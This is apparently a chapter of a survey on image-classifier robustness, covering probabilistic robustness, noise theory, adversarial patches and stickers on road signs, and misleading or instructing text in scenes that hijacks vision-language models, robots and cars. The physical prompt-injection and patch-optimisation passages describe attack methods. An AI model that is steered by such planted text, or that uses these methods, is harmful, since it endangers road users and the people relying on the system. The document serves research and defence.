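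Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that it is hard to say what q = 10 means for a user, and they propose a tolerance, ρ, instead. A classifier passes the test on an image if it is wrong for at most a share ρ of the random changes, so with ρ = 1% it has to be right for at least 99% of them. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that three of their models got right. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its full range.

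| Training method | Unaltered images | Right for 99% of random changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tolerance-based | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The tolerance-based model performs best of the three on random changes and worst under attack. It would be the sensible choice for a camera with a noisy sensor but a terrible one for a system with real attackers, where calling it "robust to 99% of perturbations" would be falsely reassuring.

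During training, Robey and colleagues replace the tolerance with the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes, which is easier to compute. This average also fits the general formula, because it equals the largest expected loss over all distributions that make no change more than 1/ρ times as likely as before. With ρ = 1%, the imagined opponent can make an unlucky change up to 100 times as likely but cannot pick a single change and use it every time.

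Ignoring even a tiny share of changes can make robustness much easier to achieve. For a simplified task with two bell-shaped clusters of data, Robey and colleagues proved that the loss in ordinary accuracy from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, provided the ignored share is fixed at any value above zero. If the share is exactly zero, the loss remains.

### From random noise to a nearby error

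*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that random and worst-case failures are closely related, at least for Gaussian noise, although the results above could suggest otherwise. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each of the n values that make up an image, and the standard deviation σ sets the typical size of those numbers.

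Start with a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. Let d be the distance from the clean image to this boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

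d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image. A noisy copy is typically much further away, at a distance of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 38.8 for a 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values). For the larger image, an attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change only about 1/170 as long as the noise. If an image had just three values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy copy.

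Even a much lower error rate would leave the nearest error close to the image. If the classifier got only one noisy copy in a million wrong, the nearest error would, by the formula, be 0.48 away, about one-eightieth of the distance that the noise moves the larger image. A model can therefore pass almost every random test and still fail under attack, as the tolerance-based model did, although Robey and colleagues used a different kind of noise.

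The exact formula does not hold for neural networks, because they are not linear. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to obtain a weaker result that holds for any classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy copies, not from the clean image.

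Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier fails on a CIFAR-10 image only when the added noise vector is longer than about 5.71. With σ = 0.1, this happens for roughly 1% of noisy copies, and most noisy copies are close to an error, as the theorem requires. But the clean image is 5.71 away from the nearest error, so no small attack on it can succeed.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the linear case. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models (ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs), they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies of an image caused errors, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. Most results were close to the linear prediction. For one picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246 from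 the clean picture, and an attack found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the prediction is more useful as a guide to scale than as a safety margin.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes the same geometry, in which the boundary is far from an image in most random directions but very close in a few. Noise rarely points in those few directions, but an attacker looks for them.

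The connection also helps testers detect defences that only appear to work. Finding the exact worst change is intractable for common networks, so testers run a search and report the worst change it finds. If the search misses more damaging changes, a poor classifier looks robust. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had merely obstructed the search, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The inventors could have discovered the problem by testing their defences on random noise, which takes little computation.

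### Where robustness failed to carry over

Ford and colleagues conclude that researchers who study attacks and those who study corruptions are working on essentially the same problem. Their data support this for noise and blur, where adversarial training helped. But adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe loss of contrast, and it also reduced accuracy in severe fog. They also found that adversarial training made one classifier of handwritten digits more resistant to small attacks but no better at handling noise.

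Taori and colleagues looked for a connection on a larger scale, with 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They had to separate robustness from general quality, since a better model tends to do better on every test. So they used 78 models with no special robustness training to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on the original test. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction. If models with 80% accuracy on the original test typically get 68% on the shifted data, a model that gets 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

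One of the new tests was ImageNetV2, a set of unmodified photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, but the models did worse on ImageNetV2. Among models with robustness training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on simulated corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

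There were exceptions. On sets of neighbouring video frames, where the score depends on the worst frame, adversarially trained models beat the prediction by 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. But these models had lost so much general accuracy that, for one common network design, they still scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on those frames than versions without adversarial training. On a test set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions, one adversarially trained model beat both the prediction and the version without adversarial training.

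Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently, but only modestly. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model, trained on 300 million images, did slightly worse than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) reported a more hopeful result. Across 21 models, accuracy loss on groups of simulated corruptions correlated with accuracy loss on four natural test sets, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.92. The lowest correlation for ImageNetV2 was 0.69.

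The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw loss of accuracy without subtracting what a model's general quality would predict. They report that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, but the set ranges from a small ResNet-18 to a very large network with extra training data, so general quality may well explain part of the correlation. The raw figure is still enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model will lose the least accuracy, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular training method caused the improvement needs the measure of Taori and colleagues.

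Laugros and colleagues also sorted 40 simulated corruptions into six categories, according to whether training on one corruption helped with another. Robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. A model that is robust to blur may therefore be no more robust to changed colours, although both count as natural robustness.

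These correlations describe image classifiers from 2021 or earlier. By contrast, the 2025 sign study by Irshad and colleagues found that training on computed damage did improve accuracy on real damage. That result is narrower, and the computed damage imitated real wear, so it was much closer to the natural changes than standard attacks are to a new set of photographs.

### What carries over from one set to another

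The formula guarantees that robustness over U carries over to any set of distributions V contained in U, because R for V cannot exceed R for U. It guarantees no such transfer if neither set contains the other.

This helps to explain the weak correlations. The attacks in the study by Taori and colleagues made only small changes. Some moved an image by at most 0.5 in ordinary distance, and others changed each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its full range. The photographs in ImageNetV2 show new scenes, which small changes to the old pictures can't produce. A ball of such changes around the old pictures is therefore very unlikely to contain the new distribution, so good results inside the ball don't guarantee good results on ImageNetV2. Some robustness could still transfer if both tests exposed the same weakness, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

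The shared formula is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. A model might fail in fog because it relies on contrast, and fail at a new hospital because it learned to read a label in the corner of the X-rays. Both failures raise R, but training on more foggy pictures would not stop the model from relying on the label. The evidence for a shared cause is strongest for Gaussian noise and small attacks, which the theorem links. No comparable theorem covers natural shifts in general, and the data from 2020 provide little evidence of a shared cause there.

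The formula also treats accuracy and robustness as one quantity. A classifier that answers "stop sign" to every picture has a high R because it is usually wrong, yet no change to a picture can alter its answer. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) counts such a classifier as maximally robust because the framework measures only whether answers stay the same. It then gives a bound that links robustness to accuracy. If a classifier is right on 91% of ordinary images, changes its answer for 5% of altered ones, and the alteration changes the correct answer for 2%, then it is right on at least 84% of altered images.

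As that last 2% shows, the correct label may change as well, but the usual adversarial formula assumes that it never does. Pydi and Jog point out that, under this assumption, even the best possible classifier has a positive adversarial risk if two classes lie closer together than 2ε. An attacker can move images of both classes to the same point between them, where no single answer is right for both.

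The formula leaves out much of a threat model. The supremum comes after the choice of f, so it corresponds to an opponent who knows the classifier perfectly and has unlimited time to search. A person with a sticker and no access to the car's software will usually do less damage than the worst case R measures. R also doesn't account for how often the worst distribution occurs or whether anyone intended it. Because f is fixed, the formula doesn't cover contaminated training data unless U also describes changes to the data that produced f.

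Choosing U is harder still for objects in the street. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels a lot, so a ball of small changes spread over the whole image does not cover it. Sinha and colleagues' method can handle this by putting an infinite penalty on changes outside a chosen region, which confines the attacker to that region. Someone still has to decide how large the region is and where on the sign it can be, which depends on what a person can reach and what passers-by would notice.

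## Physical patches, stickers and accidental marks

A printed patch is plainly visible, unlike a small change spread over every pixel, and the attacker does not control how it is photographed. The camera may be close or far away, off to one side, in full sun or at dusk, and the patch has to work in most of these conditions. A faint pattern that fools a classifier from one viewpoint often fails from another.

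### One pattern for many photographs

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, turned this requirement into a formula. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "toaster". A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in at location l after a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing, is applied to the patch. P is the probability the classifier assigns to ŷ, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. The logarithm falls without limit as P approaches zero, so a patch that works perfectly in half the images and not at all in the rest gets a poor score.

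In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the classifier answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also digitally pasted patches at random places in test images, using 400 images for each patch size. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, worked much less well, so resemblance to a toaster cannot explain most of the effect. The patch also worked against a phone app whose classifier they had not seen, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They add that people who notice such a patch may take it for art.

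The average comes from a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They maximise

E[ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ], subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε

where x is the original object, x′ is the altered one, and both averages run over transformations t from a chosen distribution T. The distance d measures how different the two look after the transformation, so the limit ε applies to what the camera sees. A wider T generally requires a larger change to the object.

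Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to fool an image classifier, then photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle", the target the researchers had picked at random, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. In the same test with a baseball, it gave the label "espresso" in 59 photographs and another wrong label in 31. It correctly identified prints of both objects without the computed patterns every time.

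Patches fit the general formula R(f, U). Each permitted patch produces its own distribution of photographs, and U is the collection of those distributions. The attacker picks the worst distribution, and the weather and camera determine the individual photographs. The maximum is therefore outside the average, because the attacker must use the same patch for every photograph. Suppose one patch always works by day and never at night, another does the reverse, and half the photographs are taken by day and half at night. Either patch succeeds 50% of the time, whereas an attacker who could switch patches between day and night would succeed every time.

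Physical patches involve both adversarial and natural robustness. Testers need an optimized patch, because random stickers leave out the attacker's choice, and they need to try it in conditions drawn at random from those the system will meet, because a patch that works in one pose may fail in others. The attacker also has a distribution-shift problem, since T, the assumed distribution of conditions, is only a guess at real lighting, cameras and printing errors. Athalye and colleagues say they could not capture the true distribution and had to use an approximation.

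A random patch is still useful as a control. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four models that plan a car's path. On one recorded drive, a patch computed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch of random texture left collision rates unchanged. The paper concludes that only targeted optimisation makes a patch effective, but one drive and one texture are weak evidence for such a general claim. Averaged over all the drives, the computed patch reduced one model's performance by at most 3.3%.

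### Road signs, from the laboratory to cars on sale

Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers were an early use of this kind of average on real, full-size objects. Their average included photographs of real signs as well as simulated changes, because simulation can miss physical effects. In the drive-by test, the car started about 250 feet from the sign and went no faster than 20 miles per hour. In the tests from fixed positions, an error counted as a successful attack only if the classifier had classified the clean sign correctly from the same position. On a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, similar stickers produced "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the fixed positions and 87.5% of the video frames.

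The researchers compared the stickers only with clean signs. Testing ordinary stickers of the same size would have shown how many of the errors came from covering part of the sign. Covering alone probably doesn't explain the result, because most of the wrong labels were the one the researchers had chosen.

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was published in reply within months. A classifier receives a cropped picture of a sign, while a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt's group soon reported that an improved version of the attack worked on a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then described altered signs that consistently fooled a car's commercial system in real driving.

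A test on one car gives little evidence about the market. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the system, including Eykholt's. Because carmakers keep their recognition models secret, the team computed each attack on two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour, in sunshine on the roof of a car park.

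Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks that transferred between models. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every sale of the five brands that the cars may have come from, and models from the same brand may run different software.

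Part of the explanation may lie outside the recognition model. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once on its approach, so an attack that hides the sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If h is the chance of success at each of m moments, the two success rates are

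hiding: hᵐ  appearing: 1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of success at each of five moments, it has a 3.1% chance of hiding a sign at all five and a 96.9% chance of making a false sign appear at least once. Wang's team applied a version of this calculation, with a different success rate for each distance, to attacks with full access to the model. Eykholt's attack hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%. For another attack, the results were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. The calculation treats the moments as independent, but they are not, because a patch that hides a sign at 20 metres probably hides it at 19 too. The gap between hiding and appearing may therefore be smaller in practice.

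The memory has the same effects when the cause is natural. It protects a car against mud that obscures a sign only at some distances, but it also makes a brief false detection last longer.

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck printed bars over about 19% of a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after a new kind of training. The sample was small, the greatest distance was only 4.58 metres, and the researchers did not compute the patches to fool these particular networks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that attacks which hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time could still leave a complete driving system unaffected.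 That finding is consistent with the car-park tests.

### Tape, pens and graffiti

Few people who put tape on a sign compute anything first. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) studies a case close to this, using plain black or white stickers placed in the same position on every sign. The stickers have no computed pattern, but their position can still be chosen deliberately.

People can also try to fool a model without knowing how it works. A Jalopnik writer once deliberately fooled a Mazda's sign recognition with marker pens and a misspelled sign (*This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*). He apparently knew nothing about the model, but his sign is adversarial under a definition based on purpose. A tester who equates "adversarial" with computed patterns would never try it.

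These distinctions matter less in road maintenance. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) puts graffiti, stickers, fading and overhanging branches in one inspection scheme, because each makes a sign harder to read. The data for its model included 406 real damaged signs and 300 with simulated damage. The scheme classifies by perturbation, which suits maintenance because a crew has to clean or replace the sign no matter who damaged it.

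It is much less clear how often ordinary graffiti misleads a sign reader. The attack studies mostly compare signs carrying a mark found by search with clean signs. The nearest figure is a baseline result from Irshad and colleagues, whose classifier misread about one in ten signs with real damage, but that damage was wear of several kinds.

### Leaves, shadows and infrared light

Some attacks use marks that also occur naturally, so the same marks can cause errors without an attacker. In a study by Etim and Szefer, 10 of 15 pairings of a leaf with a sign produced an error. All three leaves caused errors on the "merge" sign, but none did on the "yield" sign. The study used only one photograph of each sign, and a leaf could cover up to half the sign.

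A shadow can make a classifier mislabel a road sign without leaving any residue on it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) searched for triangular shadows that had this effect. Simulated shadows of typical darkness succeeded on 98.23% of images in an American set of signs and 90.47% in a German one, excluding images that were already dark or shaded. Outdoors, the researchers cast one shadow on a 25 mph sign and filmed it as the camera approached. The classifier was wrong in all 220 frames and labelled the sign "Speed Limit 35" in 95.91% of them. However, the researchers cropped the sign by hand and did not use a car's own system.

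They also retrained both classifiers on random shadows. The searched attack's success rate fell from 98% to 59% on the American signs and from 90% to 74% on the German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Preparing for natural shadows therefore gave some protection against an attacker, but after training on thousands of random shadows, the classifiers still failed on most of the searched ones.

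*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras record. The researchers put an infrared display in front of a real stop sign and a real 30 km/h sign and tested several classifiers from 5 to 20 metres. A common misclassification was "No Vehicles". Sunlight also contains infrared, but weather would not produce these shapes. Someone looking at the camera's image would be more likely to notice something wrong than a passer-by looking at the sign.

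### Pictures that systems take for the real thing

In November 2018, a camera system in the Chinese city of Ningbo wrongly identified Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, as crossing on a red light. It had photographed an advertisement with her face on the side of a bus, as Tang (2018) reported. The system displayed the picture on a large street screen used to shame jaywalkers. According to Li, in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*, the police deleted the snapshot and promised a complete upgrade.

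The face recognition system in Ningbo identified the woman's face correctly but failed to distinguish a person from a picture of one. Brown's toaster patch exploits a different weakness, since it doesn't look like a toaster to people. Training against computed patterns would not necessarily have helped in Ningbo, but checking for depth or a body might have.

Road signs produce the same kind of accidental error. The Jalopnik article describes a Tesla that kept braking on a road with no stop sign. The owner then noticed a billboard about stopping for school buses, which had a stop sign printed on it. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that a Tesla slowed and stopped for the logo in 2020. The title of an article by Schrader (2020), *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, describes another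 case. Business Insider mentions cars that mistook the sun for a red light or reacted to a truck carrying traffic lights. These are single reports about software from several years ago, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

Attackers can also cause the billboard error deliberately. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second and played it on a television as a Tesla approached. The car stopped in the middle of the road. Its depth sensors could have revealed that the sign was flat, but the car acted on the camera image. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), a fuller study by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, found the same weakness in a second commercial system, the Mobileye 630.

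The school-bus billboard and the altered advertisement differ in intent and duration, but the camera sees a stop sign in both cases. Training the car to ignore stop signs on billboards could address both, but as the Jalopnik article points out, the car might then ignore a real stop sign standing in front of a billboard.

### Misleading words in a scene

Models that combine images and language can also read text in a picture, so an attacker can mislead them without computing a pattern. In 2021 Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified the objects by their labels rather than by what they were. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites Goh and colleagues' description of this behaviour as "reading first, looking later."

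*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The model had to choose between the object and the word. In a control version, the researchers painted over the writing but left the note in place, to separate the effect of the word from that of the note. Across 99 models that match images with text, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. The table gives results for some of these models and for models that answer questions in words.

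| Model | Note painted over | Note with misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type model (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the CLIP-type model followed the note more than half the time. Both LLaVA models use the CLIP-type model to process images, but the larger one is misled by the notes less often, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly correct the image component's errors. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and sticky notes with stray nouns are a mild test.

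Text that gives a model instructions is more dangerous than text that only names an object. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), text placed in real scenes misled the models in more than 80% of tests, though less often from further away, where the letters were smaller. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that text worked better when it fitted the scene. This makes the problem harder, because misleading signs that fit their surroundings also look most like genuine signs.

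*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) tested 20 written instructions on robots that sort objects. Masking all text in the image before it reached the model stopped every attack, but it might also stop the robot from reading labels it needs. Self-driving cars have the same problem because they have to follow road signs put up by strangers.

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. In their example, the words "TURN RIGHT" guide a car around a roadblock in one scene, belong to an irrelevant parking sign in another, and send the car off a cliff in a third. Because the wording is identical, they classify such text by its consequences. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none reliably followed the helpful signs while resisting the misleading ones. Six existing defences lost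 too many of the helpful signs. Their own defence, which describes the scene in one step and decides what to do in another, kept over 95% of the helpful signs and let about 3% of the misleading ones succeed. This suggests that context can often show whether to obey a sign even when nobody knows who put it there.

### What an investigator could establish

Suppose a car misreads a marked sign, and investigators have only the camera image and the car's model. They can paint over the mark, as Westerhoff's team did with the sticky notes, to see whether the model's answer changes. They can also replace it with random marks of the same size to see whether it is unusually harmful, and test the image on other models. If only the car's model misreads the sign, someone with access to that model might have made the mark, although the model may just have an odd weakness there.

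None of this proves intent. The inference depends on how common attacks are:

odds of attack after the tests = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is under attack than by accident

Suppose that accidental stickers outnumber attacks by 10,000 to 1, and that a sticker is 1,000 times likelier to be this harmful if someone computed it to fool the model. An accident is then still 10 times likelier than an attack. A pattern that matches a published attack would shift the odds much further towards an attack, while a leaf or a shadow provides much less evidence of intent.

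The evidence that could settle the cause is mostly outside the picture.

| In the picture | Possible causes | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Vandal or computed attack | The sticker itself, files on a suspect's computer |
| Leaf on a sign | Wind or a person | Witnesses, footage from other cameras |
| Shadow on a sign | Chance or a placed object | The object, the time and the sun's position |
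| Stop sign on a screen | Ordinary advertisement or tampering | The screen's playback and access logs |
| Written instruction | Official sign, irrelevant notice or attack | The road authority's or site owner's records |

Much of this evidence disappears quickly. A shadow moves within minutes, and an image shown for half a second is gone before a driver looks up. In Americans for BGU's *Phantom Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the altered advertisement, says the driver would not notice the image or understand why the car had reacted. An incident report written that day could accurately record the false detection of a stop sign, but not whether the failure belonged under Article 15(4) or Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

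The Jalopnik article suggests putting a machine-readable code on traffic signs so that cars could recognise genuine ones. This would expose many home-made signs, but not a patch on a genuine sign, whose code would still be valid. A photograph of a genuine sign on a billboard could also reproduce the code.

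## Searching ordinary changes for the worst case

A tester may be able to make a classifier fail just by tilting the camera, without adding anything to the scene. Any one of the tilted photographs could have come from an ordinary user, but a tester who tries hundreds of tilts and keeps the one that causes an error no longer has an ordinary sample. Such a test uses natural perturbations but selects among them in a way that researchers usually associate with attackers.

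### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, ran this search on standard image classifiers. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. A rotation by the angle θ followed by a shift of (δu, δv) moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

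u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Three numbers therefore describe every change in the set, whereas an attacker who can alter each pixel of a 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 numbers to choose.

The researchers chose the three numbers in four ways. The simplest was a single random draw for each image. In the "worst-of-10" test, they made ten random draws and kept the one that the classifier handled worst. For the grid search, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all, and counted the image as a failure if any combination caused an error. The gradient search began at a random point and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that increased the loss fastest. The table gives the accuracy for each method.

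| How the tester chose the change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search did about as well as one random draw at finding rotations and shifts that fool a classifier, though it is the standard tool for finding small harmful changes to pixels. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they saw many low peaks, and gradient search gets stuck on the nearest one because it only climbs. The angles that fool a classifier can also lie in separate clusters, with correct answers in between. A tester who relied on gradient search would have reported 63% accuracy for an ImageNet classifier that gets only 31% of images right on the grid. Even 31% may be too high, because the grid doesn't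 test the angles and shifts between its 775 points.

Rotating an image cuts off its corners, so some errors might come from missing parts of the object. To check this, the researchers put a black border around the images so that nothing was lost, and trained new classifiers on them. Grid search then reduced ImageNet accuracy further, to 15.4%.

The failures were spread unevenly across pictures. If every ImageNet picture had the same 63.4% chance of surviving a random draw, only about 1% would survive ten, but 47.8% did. Most pictures failed at only a small share of the grid points, while a significant minority failed at a fifth or more.

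The random draws made a tilt of 29 degrees as likely as a tilt of 1 degree, whereas most people hold a camera roughly level. The 63.4% figure therefore probably understates how well the classifier would do on ordinary tilted photographs.

How the changes are chosen also matters in training. Adding random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet training pictures raised accuracy on random changes from 63.4% to 68.6%, but accuracy under grid search rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by ten percentage points. Training on the worst of ten random draws raised accuracy under grid search to 52.8% with no loss on unaltered pictures, though training took about six times as long. Adversarial training against small pixel changes helped little, and on handwritten digits it cut accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%.

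### An error at one position in a thousand

Even without an attacker, two correct measurements of the same classifier can differ widely because of the selection rule alone. Suppose a classifier gets each image wrong at 0.1% of positions and right at all the others. A tester who draws one random position per image will measure an average error of about 0.1%. A tester who searches every position will find a failure for every image, so the worst-case error is 100%.

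A tester with a limited number of random tries gets a result somewhere in between. The chance of finding at least one failure on an image in n independent tries is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Random tries per image | Images on which the tester finds an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If a tester reports finding errors on 63% of images, that figure depends as much on how many tries the tester made as on the classifier, so it means little without the number of tries.

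A second classifier might fail at every position on one image in a thousand and never fail on the rest. Its average error is 0.1%, like the first classifier's, but its worst-case error is also 0.1%, so it withstands a search far better. The first may still be better for ordinary users, because someone whose photograph fails can take another, whereas the second will never give a right answer to someone whose object it fails on. The measures between average and worst case that Rice, Robey and their colleagues proposed would distinguish the two classifiers, but someone would still have to decide which kind of failure matters more.

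### Objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 3D graphics software to turn and move models of 30 objects, most of them vehicles, because rotating a flat photograph cannot show a bus from below. A standard classifier was right 83.2% of the time from 36 common viewpoints per object. At random orientations and positions, its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. Turning an object only 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the classifier labelled correctly could cause an error.

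The 3.09% does not estimate accuracy on the road, because the random draws made an upside-down fire truck as likely as an upright one and included distant objects, on which the classifier did worse. However, the team also found misclassified photographs online of real vehicles in unusual poses. An overturned school bus is rare, but a self-driving car that meets one has to recognise it as an obstacle.

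Alcorn and colleagues also report that more than 99% of the poses that fooled their main classifier fooled two others trained on the same photographs. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it sounds, because if each classifier fails on about 97% of random poses, their errors will overlap almost completely even if the errors are unrelated. Similarly, the 75.5% overlap with an object detector trained on different pictures is hard to interpret without the detector's overall error rate.

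The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) puts this work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data. The search looks for poses that lower accuracy, as an attacker would, but these poses need not be close to the original ones and can occur without an attacker.

Newer models can do much better on unusual poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and models to choose between two names for a rotated object. People with unlimited time chose correctly in 98.9% of cases, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in 97.7%. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1%, and the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time also did markedly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. Later models have replaced all of these, but the scores show that near-human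 performance on this test was already possible.

The same study measured how choosing test images by a network's failures affected the results. The researchers rendered each of 51 objects in 180 random rotations and used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the test images. EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses, but poses it got wrong made up 45 of the 96 rotated test images. The best vision network scored 70.1% on all 96 and 82% on those EfficientNet had recognised, which implies a score below 60% on the rest, where guessing would give 50%. People still did much better than that network on the easier images, so the selection accounts for only part of the gap.

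A generative model can replace the graphics software when a change is hard to describe with a few numbers. Irshad and colleagues used one to add rust and fading to road signs. But a search for errors may favour pictures in which the generator, rather than the classifier, has made the mistake. People rated the generated damage in that study as somewhat less realistic than real damage, so some of the failures may come from damage that would not appear on a real road.

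### Photographs chosen because a classifier failed

ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, tests every model on the same corrupted pictures and doesn't search for each model's worst case. A model can therefore do well on it and still fail badly on a pattern of fog that the benchmark doesn't contain.

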